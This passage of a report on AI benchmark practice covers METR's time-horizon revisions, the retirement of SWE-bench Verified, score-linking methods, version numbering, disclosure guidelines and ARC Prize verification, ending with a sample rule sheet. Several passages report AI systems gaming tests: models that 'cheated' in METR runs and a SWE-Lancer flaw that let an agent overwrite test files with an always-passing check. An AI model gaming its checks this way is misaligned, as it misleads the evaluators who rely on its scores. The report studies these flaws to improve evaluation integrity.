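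The other 19 models kept only their old estimates. Some were no longer available, and METR judged others too far from the leading edge to affect the trend. For the trend since 2019, METR therefore combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. This match is little evidence of how the revision would affect early models, because both trends use the same estimates for the first three.

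A later correction changed only the analysis, so METR could recalculate the estimates without running any model again. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explained that fixing a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR lists versions 1.0 and 1.1 separately and publishes the raw data. But it kept the label 1.1 after the correction, so two people quoting a "Time Horizon 1.1" figure for the same model may give different numbers.

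Replacing the suite helped METR for only a few months. By June, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated that METR considered no figure robust.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a revision of SWE-bench, which contained many tasks with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these with the best open-source harness, double that harness's score on the original set. The gain came from the choice of tasks, and giving the new set its own name made the gain harder to mistake for progress in AI.

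Epoch AI changed how it runs SWE-bench Verified but kept the benchmark's name. On February 12, 2026, it upgraded the harness, the environments in which the code runs and the token limits, and retested key models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that performance improved "significantly", but its changelog gives no before-and-after scores. Even with those scores, readers couldn't tell which of the three upgrades contributed most to the improvement, because Epoch AI made them together. A summary by gu-log, *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), sets Epoch AI's 68% for GPT-5.1 beside the 76.3% that OpenAI reported. Those scores come from different evaluators, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the upgrade.

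Epoch AI was more careful about a smaller change. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. When it recalculated a published GPT-5 Mini result without those tasks, the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. It also calculated a maximum possible effect of 3.2 points, for a model that failed all 16 tasks and solved everything else.

Eleven days after Epoch AI's upgrade, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow improvement. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. For example,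 one task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the task description never mentioned that name, so correct fixes that named the function anything else failed.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 prompt three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized of the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some task descriptions or of the human programmers' fixes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks in training.

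Later scores fit that conclusion. The audit found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 84%. But in September 2026, *SWE-bench Verified* from Vals AI, an independent testing company, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. Unless Vals AI had repaired the tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have become very good at guessing what a project's maintainers would do, or it may have remembered the fixes, and we can't tell which from the score.

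Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models. The first and third systems on its list are only four tasks apart out of 500. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% were broken. Its automated review with a final human check flagged 200 tasks, while a separate group of engineers flagged 249.

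Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Evaluators who have kept the results for each task can calculate the second score for every old model without running anything again. This score removes the effect of broken tests but not of contamination, since a model may also have memorised the tasks in the cleaner subset.

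### Linking through shared tasks or shared models

When evaluators can't run every model under every set of rules, they can sometimes estimate the missing comparisons. Schools face a similar problem when students sit different exams. If two exams share some questions, the results on those questions show which group of students is stronger. If some students sit both exams, their results show which exam is harder.

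To link scores through shared tasks, evaluators need results for each task, not just an average. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* analyses the results of 134 systems on all 500 tasks in the benchmark of the same name. It uses the *Rasch model*, in which the chance of success depends only on the difference between a system's ability and a task's difficulty. The lab fitted the model to 80% of the 67,000 results. When the lab drew one success and one failure at random from the rest, the model gave the success the higher probability about 94% of the time. With difficulties estimated this well, evaluators could replace half of the tasks and use the remaining half to compare old and new systems on one scale.

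The Epoch Capabilities Index links through shared models. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α, the slope, controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

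Suppose an old model has taken only benchmark X, a new model only benchmark Y, and a third model both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. The third model scored 80% on X and 30% on Y, so by the formula Y is 22.3 points more difficult than X. The old model scored 50% on X, so its capability equals X's difficulty. The new model scored 60% on Y, which puts its capability 4.1 points above Y's difficulty. The new model is therefore 26.4 points more capable than the old one.

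Suppose the third model was tested on Y in a poor harness and would have scored 50% in the new model's harness. Y is then only 13.9 points harder than X, and the new model's lead shrinks to 17.9 points. The poor harness had inflated that lead by 8.5 points, over 40% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. No one could detect the error from the three models' scores alone.

A harness distorts the comparison if it holds back some models more than others, as it did with the three sizes of GPT-5.4. If it holds back every model equally, the formula treats the benchmark as more difficult and the comparison is unaffected. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself with consistent settings,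 but the scores from outside sources generally came from different harnesses. Using many benchmarks reduces the effect of such errors unless they all favour the same company's models. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and includes its own runs and independent leaderboards partly for that reason.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. It predicts most scores fairly well, but on SWE-bench Verified it underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A single number describes people even less well. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles and little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models show the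 opposite pattern. No single ranking can reproduce both results, so the post uses four separate skills.

Evaluators could treat the old and new rules as two benchmarks and use the formula to estimate a difficulty and slope for each. In the invented example with scores of 40, 55, 60 and 70, the formula then fits all four exactly, because the new rules can have a lower slope. With only two models, evaluators can't tell whether the new rules compress everyone's scores or favour one model, which is another reason to include a third model in the overlap runs. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark in two effectively doubles its weight in the index.

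First Proof's June and October rounds shared no problems and no unchanged system, so no formula can separate the effect of better systems from the effect of easier problems. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), argues that evaluators should assess the whole versioned workflow, including the tools, human interventions and review.

First Proof could link its rounds by entering one system from the previous round, unchanged, in each new round. That system would have to run before the solutions come out, because many of the systems can search the web. Testing new systems on old problems wouldn't work as well, since the published solutions may be in their training data.

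### Version numbers

Readers should be able to tell from a version number which scores they can compare. The official SWE-bench site reports tests of language models in a simple harness and labels each result with the harness's release number. According to SWE-bench, results from releases 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable, because 2.x receives the model's actions in a structured format instead of extracting them from its text. But the release number covers all of the harness's code, so it can change even when nothing relevant to the benchmark has changed.

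Epoch AI's log is more useful because it records whether each change should affect scores. Version 2.0.0 was the major upgrade, and Epoch AI didn't expect the changes in the next three versions to alter existing results. Evaluators can check such expectations by rerunning one or two models.

For most changes, evaluators can ask whether the systems could have acted differently under the new rule. If not, the change is a correction, and the new score can be calculated from the saved outputs. In July 2026, for example, Snorkel AI (2026) replaced the single AI judge on its programming benchmark with a panel of two, which can score existing answers. The change lowered scores by around 4% on average. Saved outputs are not enough when a token limit is raised, because nobody knows what a system would have done with the extra tokens. The table applies this test to a benchmark that is now at version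 2.0.0.

| Change | New version | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| Software update that shouldn't affect scores | 2.0.1 | Keep them, after a check with one or two models |
| Corrected answer key, new judge or corrected analysis | 2.1.0 | Recalculate all of them from saved outputs |
| Removal of broken tasks | 2.1.0 | Recalculate all of them on the remaining tasks |
| Clearer wording for a few tasks | 2.1.0 | Run those tasks again, or mark the old scores as 2.0 |
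| New harness, tools, time limit or number of attempts | 3.0.0 | Run the overlap models again and mark the rest as version 2 |
| Many new tasks of the same kind | 3.0.0 | Same as for a new harness |
| Tasks that test a different ability | New name | Archive them |

Under this scheme, METR's January revision and Scale AI's higher limits on SWE-Bench Pro would each have counted as a new major version, and METR's March correction as a minor one. Scale AI shows the results from the old limits in grey, but the colour is lost when someone copies a number into an article.

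A correction can still change a ranking, so evaluators should keep the old scores available next to the new ones. They should also release corrections and harness changes separately. If they release the correction as version 2.1.0 and the new harness as 3.0.0 a week later, readers can see the effect of each.

Evaluators have to do overlap runs before companies withdraw the old models. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks while both models were still available, although it wasn't yet using its new software. Evaluators who expect a revision can do the same as soon as the new tasks are ready. Models that anyone can download make good permanent reference points, because no company can withdraw or quietly update a saved copy.

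Evaluators can also state in the first version of the rules when the benchmark will end. For a programming benchmark, they might stop ranking new models once three systems from different companies exceed 95%, or once auditors find faults in more than a tenth of a random sample of its tasks. If evaluators choose such limits before they know who will reach them, a company that is behind can't easily accuse them of retiring the test to protect the leader.

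## Publishing the rules and checking that they were followed

Outsiders benefit from a benchmark's rules only if they can read the rules and check whether evaluators followed them. Governments and researchers have published several guidelines on what evaluators should record and disclose. Following them is almost entirely voluntary, and the documentation for most published scores falls far short of the guidelines.

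### Three sets of guidelines

In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarizes the reporting part, under which evaluators should quantify uncertainty, consider publishing the result for each task as well as the average, and avoid claiming more than the test supports. The draft treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft also identifies internet access as an especially consequential choice.

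The July 2026 guide from NAAIMES has the longest list of items to record, including the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompts and settings, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded, and keep full logs of both the tested model and any model that graded its answers. But the guide is mostly about record-keeping and has no section on reporting. A team could follow nearly all of it and publish little more than a score, a margin of error and the reasoning effort.

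*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for people who build benchmarks for *agents*, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Its 13 reporting items include estimating how much any flaw that can't be removed distorts the scores, and publishing the score of a trivial system. In the airline part of tau-bench, a simulated customer makes some requests that are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a system passes these tasks if the booking stays unchanged. A system that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

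| | NIST's draft | NAAIMES's guide | Zhu and colleagues' checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Staff who run automated benchmarks | Outside evaluators using existing benchmarks | Builders of benchmarks for agents |
| Purpose of the test | Document | Document | Publish |
| Uncertainty | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Settings of each run | Document | Document | No reporting item |
| Transcripts | Publish (emerging practice) | Keep | No reporting item |
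| Known flaws | Limit the claims | Document | Publish, with their estimated effect |
| Binding | No | No | No |

All three ask evaluators to define what they are measuring and to report how uncertain the result is, but they omit different things. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. They therefore wanted NIST to ask for the variation between repeated runs of each task, which an average doesn't show. NAAIMES leaves tests of agents and the interpretation of results to other documents, although much of the confusion over ARC-AGI-3 was about those two subjects. Zhu and colleagues' reporting items describe the benchmark rather than a particular run, so they don't include spending limits, attempts or human help.

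Canada's innovation department, ISED, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as a companion post to the NAAIMES guide. The post adds a request that evaluators disclose their relationship with the company whose model they test.

The European Union has the closest thing to a legal requirement. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are sound and apply outside the test. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. These requirements concern tests for serious risks, so they wouldn't cover a press release about an olympiad score.

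NIST takes an intermediate approach in a separate draft on AI documentation. Adopting it is voluntary, but anyone who claims to conform must meet every requirement marked "shall". This would let others check the claim against specific requirements, which they can't do when a company says only that it follows best practice.

### What evaluators publish in practice

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a team led from the University of Oxford had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. About half set out to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without defining them clearly. In 27%, researchers chose at least some tasks because they were convenient to obtain. For example, problems from an exam that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's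 success on them is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

The review covered the papers that introduced benchmarks, not the announcements in which companies later quote scores. Its findings don't mean that 84% of the benchmarks ranked models wrongly, because a large lead can be genuine even if nobody calculated a margin of error. But readers of those papers often couldn't tell whether a lead was due to chance.

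Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks in more detail. None met all 13 reporting items, and eight were published with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, met seven. It had public code, a private test set and a discussion of how a system might game the scoring. This disclosure allowed outsiders to find a fault that it hadn't prevented: an agent could overwrite the benchmark's test files with a check that always passes, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

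*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), the largest audit of published scores, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and measure had the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, this was the randomness setting and the maximum output length. For agents, it also included the harness, the test plan and the limits. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of combinations, and the plan and the limits were missing for every agent result.

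One comparison covered 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' records contained none.

These figures probably understate how much evaluators disclose. The audit relied on records that software and volunteers had gathered from leaderboards and testing tools, and these may lack a company's settings even when its system card gives them. The 96.5% therefore measures how often scores are recorded without their settings, which matters to anyone who copies numbers from a leaderboard, but it isn't the share of evaluators who keep their settings secret.

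The audit also found that the typical benchmark had only three of the 28 recommended documentation fields (10.7%). This finding is even weaker, because many of those fields come from automatically written descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The field for a preregistration link was empty for every benchmark, but it is a new field that the project added itself, so this doesn't mean that nobody preregisters.

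### Who can check a score

A developer can check its own score most thoroughly, because it has the complete logs, including the reasoning it hides from customers, and knows which tools ran on its servers. But it also has the most to gain from a high score, and it can leave out runs that went badly without anyone noticing.

The benchmark's owner holds the hidden tasks and the marking software, and can test every company's system in the same way. If the owner runs the systems on its own machines, as First Proof did in June, it can also vouch that no human helped. An owner that reaches a model over the internet can't see what happens on the company's side. Owners have interests too, since a benchmark gets more attention and funding when leading companies use it.

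A third party can catch both the owner's mistakes and the developer's. But it needs access to the model and the tasks, and whoever grants it can attach conditions, such as OpenAI's right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. NIST is trying to provide a neutral alternative with its blind-data programme, in which developers volunteer their models for tests in a closed environment. The programme is still small, and PYMNTS reports that it will begin with models that handle both images and text.

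In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. That party was usually someone other than the model's developer, so the main problem was a lack of repeat tests rather than developers testing their own models. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for chance, and two runs of the same model on a 200-question test can easily differ by that much. Still, when only one score is available, a second tester might get a noticeably different one.

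### ARC Prize's verification process

ARC Prize has one of the most detailed published procedures. Each company whose model it tests must sign a *zero data retention* agreement, a promise not to keep the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize can't inspect the companies' servers to check that they keep this promise, and it acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. As a further defence, it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

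ARC Prize has more control when outside developers apply for verification. Their full solution must be open source. ARC Prize reads the code to check that it doesn't record the tasks or contact unknown services, then replaces the public tasks with hidden, semi-private ones and runs the program itself. It compares the public and semi-private scores, because a system that has memorised the public tasks should do worse on the hidden ones. It accepts a result if the two scores are within 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3.

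The 15-point allowance makes the check weak when scores are low. A system that scored 14% on the public games through memorisation and zero on the hidden ones would pass.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores from model to model, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This makes sense on ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, because a leak would raise the lower semi-private score. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expects the semi-private score to be higher, so a leak would widen the gap. On any version, the gap will also shrink without a leak as models approach 100% on both sets.

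Companies can't delay or suppress a result once ARC Prize is due to publish it. ARC Prize has 30 days to publish, counted from the test if the model is already public and from the release if it isn't. The policy sets no deadline for a model that the company never releases, so a company could in principle have several versions tested, release the best and leave the other scores unpublished, as companies did on LMArena. ARC Prize discourages this by telling companies that its tests are not a development tool and by choosing for itself which models to test.

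The ARC Prize Foundation takes money from the companies it tests. It announced donations from five AI laboratories when it launched the verification programme. It discloses all donors, who get no special access to hidden tasks and no say over testing or publication. Staff and board members who hold shares in a tested company, advise it or have a job offer from it must disclose this and withdraw from decisions about that company.

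A panel of three professors from New York University, the Santa Fe Institute and Columbia reviews the testing policy. At launch, the panel had four members, and its task was to audit the testing process. Under the current policy, it provides a "high-level review" and doesn't examine every result, so the panel's existence isn't evidence that a professor has checked a particular score.

If ARC Prize suspects someone of manipulating a result, it investigates and consults the panel. It can remove the score, announce the removal publicly and ban the offender permanently. These penalties are a stronger deterrent than anything in the three sets of guidelines, but they apply to entrants and not to ARC Prize itself. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores from runs that cost more than its own $10,000 limit and did not explain why. An annual audit in which the panel compared a few results with the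 written rules could have caught this.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Around the same time, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI hadn't mentioned this in its original paper, published in November, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

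Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch AI would keep back to check scores independently. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results.

The dispute spread through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied there that a contract had limited what the organisation could disclose, and that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train its models on the material. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Besiroglu as saying that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start. Besiroglu also described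 the holdout set as an extra safeguard, but *bruce's shortform* pointed out, citing Epoch AI's lead mathematician on the project, that the set didn't exist yet.

OpenAI said that it hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, and no evidence has emerged that it did, but outsiders couldn't check. Even if a company keeps a promise not to train on the problems, it can use the answers to score dozens of versions of a model and keep the best, or to adjust the harness until the score rises.

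When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%. OpenAI's original score may still have been correct. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different subset of the problems, and the released model was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

A holdout set would have helped, but it could have missed a modest gain from OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch AI planned a holdout of 50 problems. Suppose a model scored 25% on the other 250 and had gained nothing from OpenAI's access to them. Its holdout score could still differ by up to about 13 points through chance alone, at the usual 95% level. A holdout score of 15% would therefore be consistent with no gain from access, and a gain of 8 points would probably go undetected.

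FrontierMath and ARC-AGI both received money from AI companies. The important difference is that OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's answers, while ARC Prize's donors have none of ARC-AGI's hidden answers. Funding alone can still influence which tasks a benchmark includes, so evaluators should disclose funding as well as access. Epoch AI now lists its funding, including commissioned work on benchmarks, on a public page. In any future arrangement like FrontierMath's, the benchmark's owner should put the limits on how the tasks can be used in writing and, before the first score appears, publish who has seen which tasks.

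### What disclosure costs and how to reduce the cost

Published tasks and transcripts can end up in the training data of later models. Epoch AI publishes the logs of most of its own tests but makes visitors solve a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. For FrontierMath, it shows logs for only ten public problems. Readers can use these to see how the test works, but not to confirm the overall score.

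Evaluators who keep tasks secret can still prove later that they didn't swap them. Before the test, they publish a *hash* of the task file. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Once the evaluators retire and release the tasks, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. The same method works for a confidential analysis plan.

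Some material, such as questions about building weapons or prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, is too dangerous ever to publish. ISED recommends three levels of disclosure. The public would get enough to understand the result without being able to misuse it, trusted bodies such as government institutes would get more under suitable controls, and the developer would get the details it needs to fix any weakness.

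The same approach can protect trade secrets. A company may refuse to publish a model's private reasoning because rivals could train on it, but allow an auditor to read it. The auditor can then confirm publicly that the company made 500 runs, that nobody intervened and that no run is missing. To look for missing runs, the auditor can compare the logs with the provider's usage records. If the records show enough tokens for 700 runs, the company has to account for the other 200. Readers still have to trust the auditor, so the report should state who chose and paid the auditor and whether the company could edit the findings.

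Small groups can't afford everything on these lists, and NAAIMES acknowledges that it is unclear which items a group with little money should do first. The items that take the least work are a sensible place to start. The model version, settings, limits and number of attempts are already in the files that run the test, so publishing them takes minutes. Reuel and colleagues' software also fills in its records from existing sources, because earlier documentation schemes that relied on manual forms never became widespread.

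Repeated runs and transcript reviews take much more time and money. If a person needs ten minutes to read a transcript, reviewing 500 takes about 83 hours, while reviewing a random sample of 50 takes about eight. If 25 of the 500 transcripts show cheating, the sample has about a 93% chance of including at least one. If only five do, the chance falls to about 41%, so evaluators who worry about rare cheating also need software that scans every transcript.

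ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 of the computing costs for each new high score it verifies. But it tests commercial models only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, partly because it thinks a large customer base discourages them from tuning a model to one benchmark. Smaller developers mostly have to use the community leaderboard, where ARC Prize doesn't verify scores by default. A public programme like NIST's could help smaller developers more than another set of guidelines would.

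### A rule sheet for 100 software repairs

The rules of a simple benchmark can fit on one page. The sheet below is for Repair-100, an invented test of whether AI systems can fix bugs in companies' private software. The benchmark's owner publishes the sheet two weeks before the first run.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how often a system on public sale fixes a bug in one attempt. The tasks are 100 bugs, drawn at random from the 640 that engineers at 12 companies fixed in their private Python code in October 2026. |
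| Entrants | Any model on general sale on November 2, 2026, at its default settings. The owner runs every test. |
| Harness | Repair-100 harness 1.0, with public code. It keeps the model's earlier reasoning and summarises long conversations if the provider offers these features, and the report lists which ones it used. |
| Tools | Command line, file editor, the project's visible tests and an offline copy of the documentation. No internet. |
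| Budgets | Five separate attempts per bug, all counted. Each may take up to one hour and $5 at the prices of November 2. At the limit, the owner scores the code as it stands. |
| Human help | None after the start. The owner restarts an attempt once if a server fails, and records it. |
| Scoring | An attempt succeeds if the code passes the hidden tests, which two engineers have checked. Refusals and empty answers fail. The main result is the success rate over all 500 attempts, with a 95% interval based on the variation between bugs. |
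| Cheating | The instructions forbid the system to read or change the hidden tests or anything outside the project's folder. Software scans every transcript, and people check all flagged attempts and 50 others. Confirmed cases count as failures, and the report also gives the score without them. |
| Reporting | Within 30 days, whatever the result: scores for each bug, tokens, cost, time, restarts, the score of a system that does nothing, all funders and everyone who has seen the tasks. Logs for ten bugs are public. A named auditor gets the rest. |
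| Version | 1.0.0, with a hash of the tasks published on November 2. New tools, budgets or harness make it 2.0.0. The owner retires the tasks once systems from three companies exceed 95%. |

Testing one system costs at most $2,500, apart from restarts and staff time. Suppose a system called Mender 2.1 succeeds in 310 of its 500 attempts, and its success rates on the individual bugs have a standard deviation of 41 points. The margin of error is then about 8 points, and the result supports this claim:

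In November 2026, Mender 2.1 fixed bugs from 12 companies' private Python code in 62% of single attempts (95% confidence interval 54–70%), as judged by hidden tests. It ran at its default settings under version 1.0.0 of the Repair-100 rules, with no internet access or human help and a limit of one hour and $5 per attempt.
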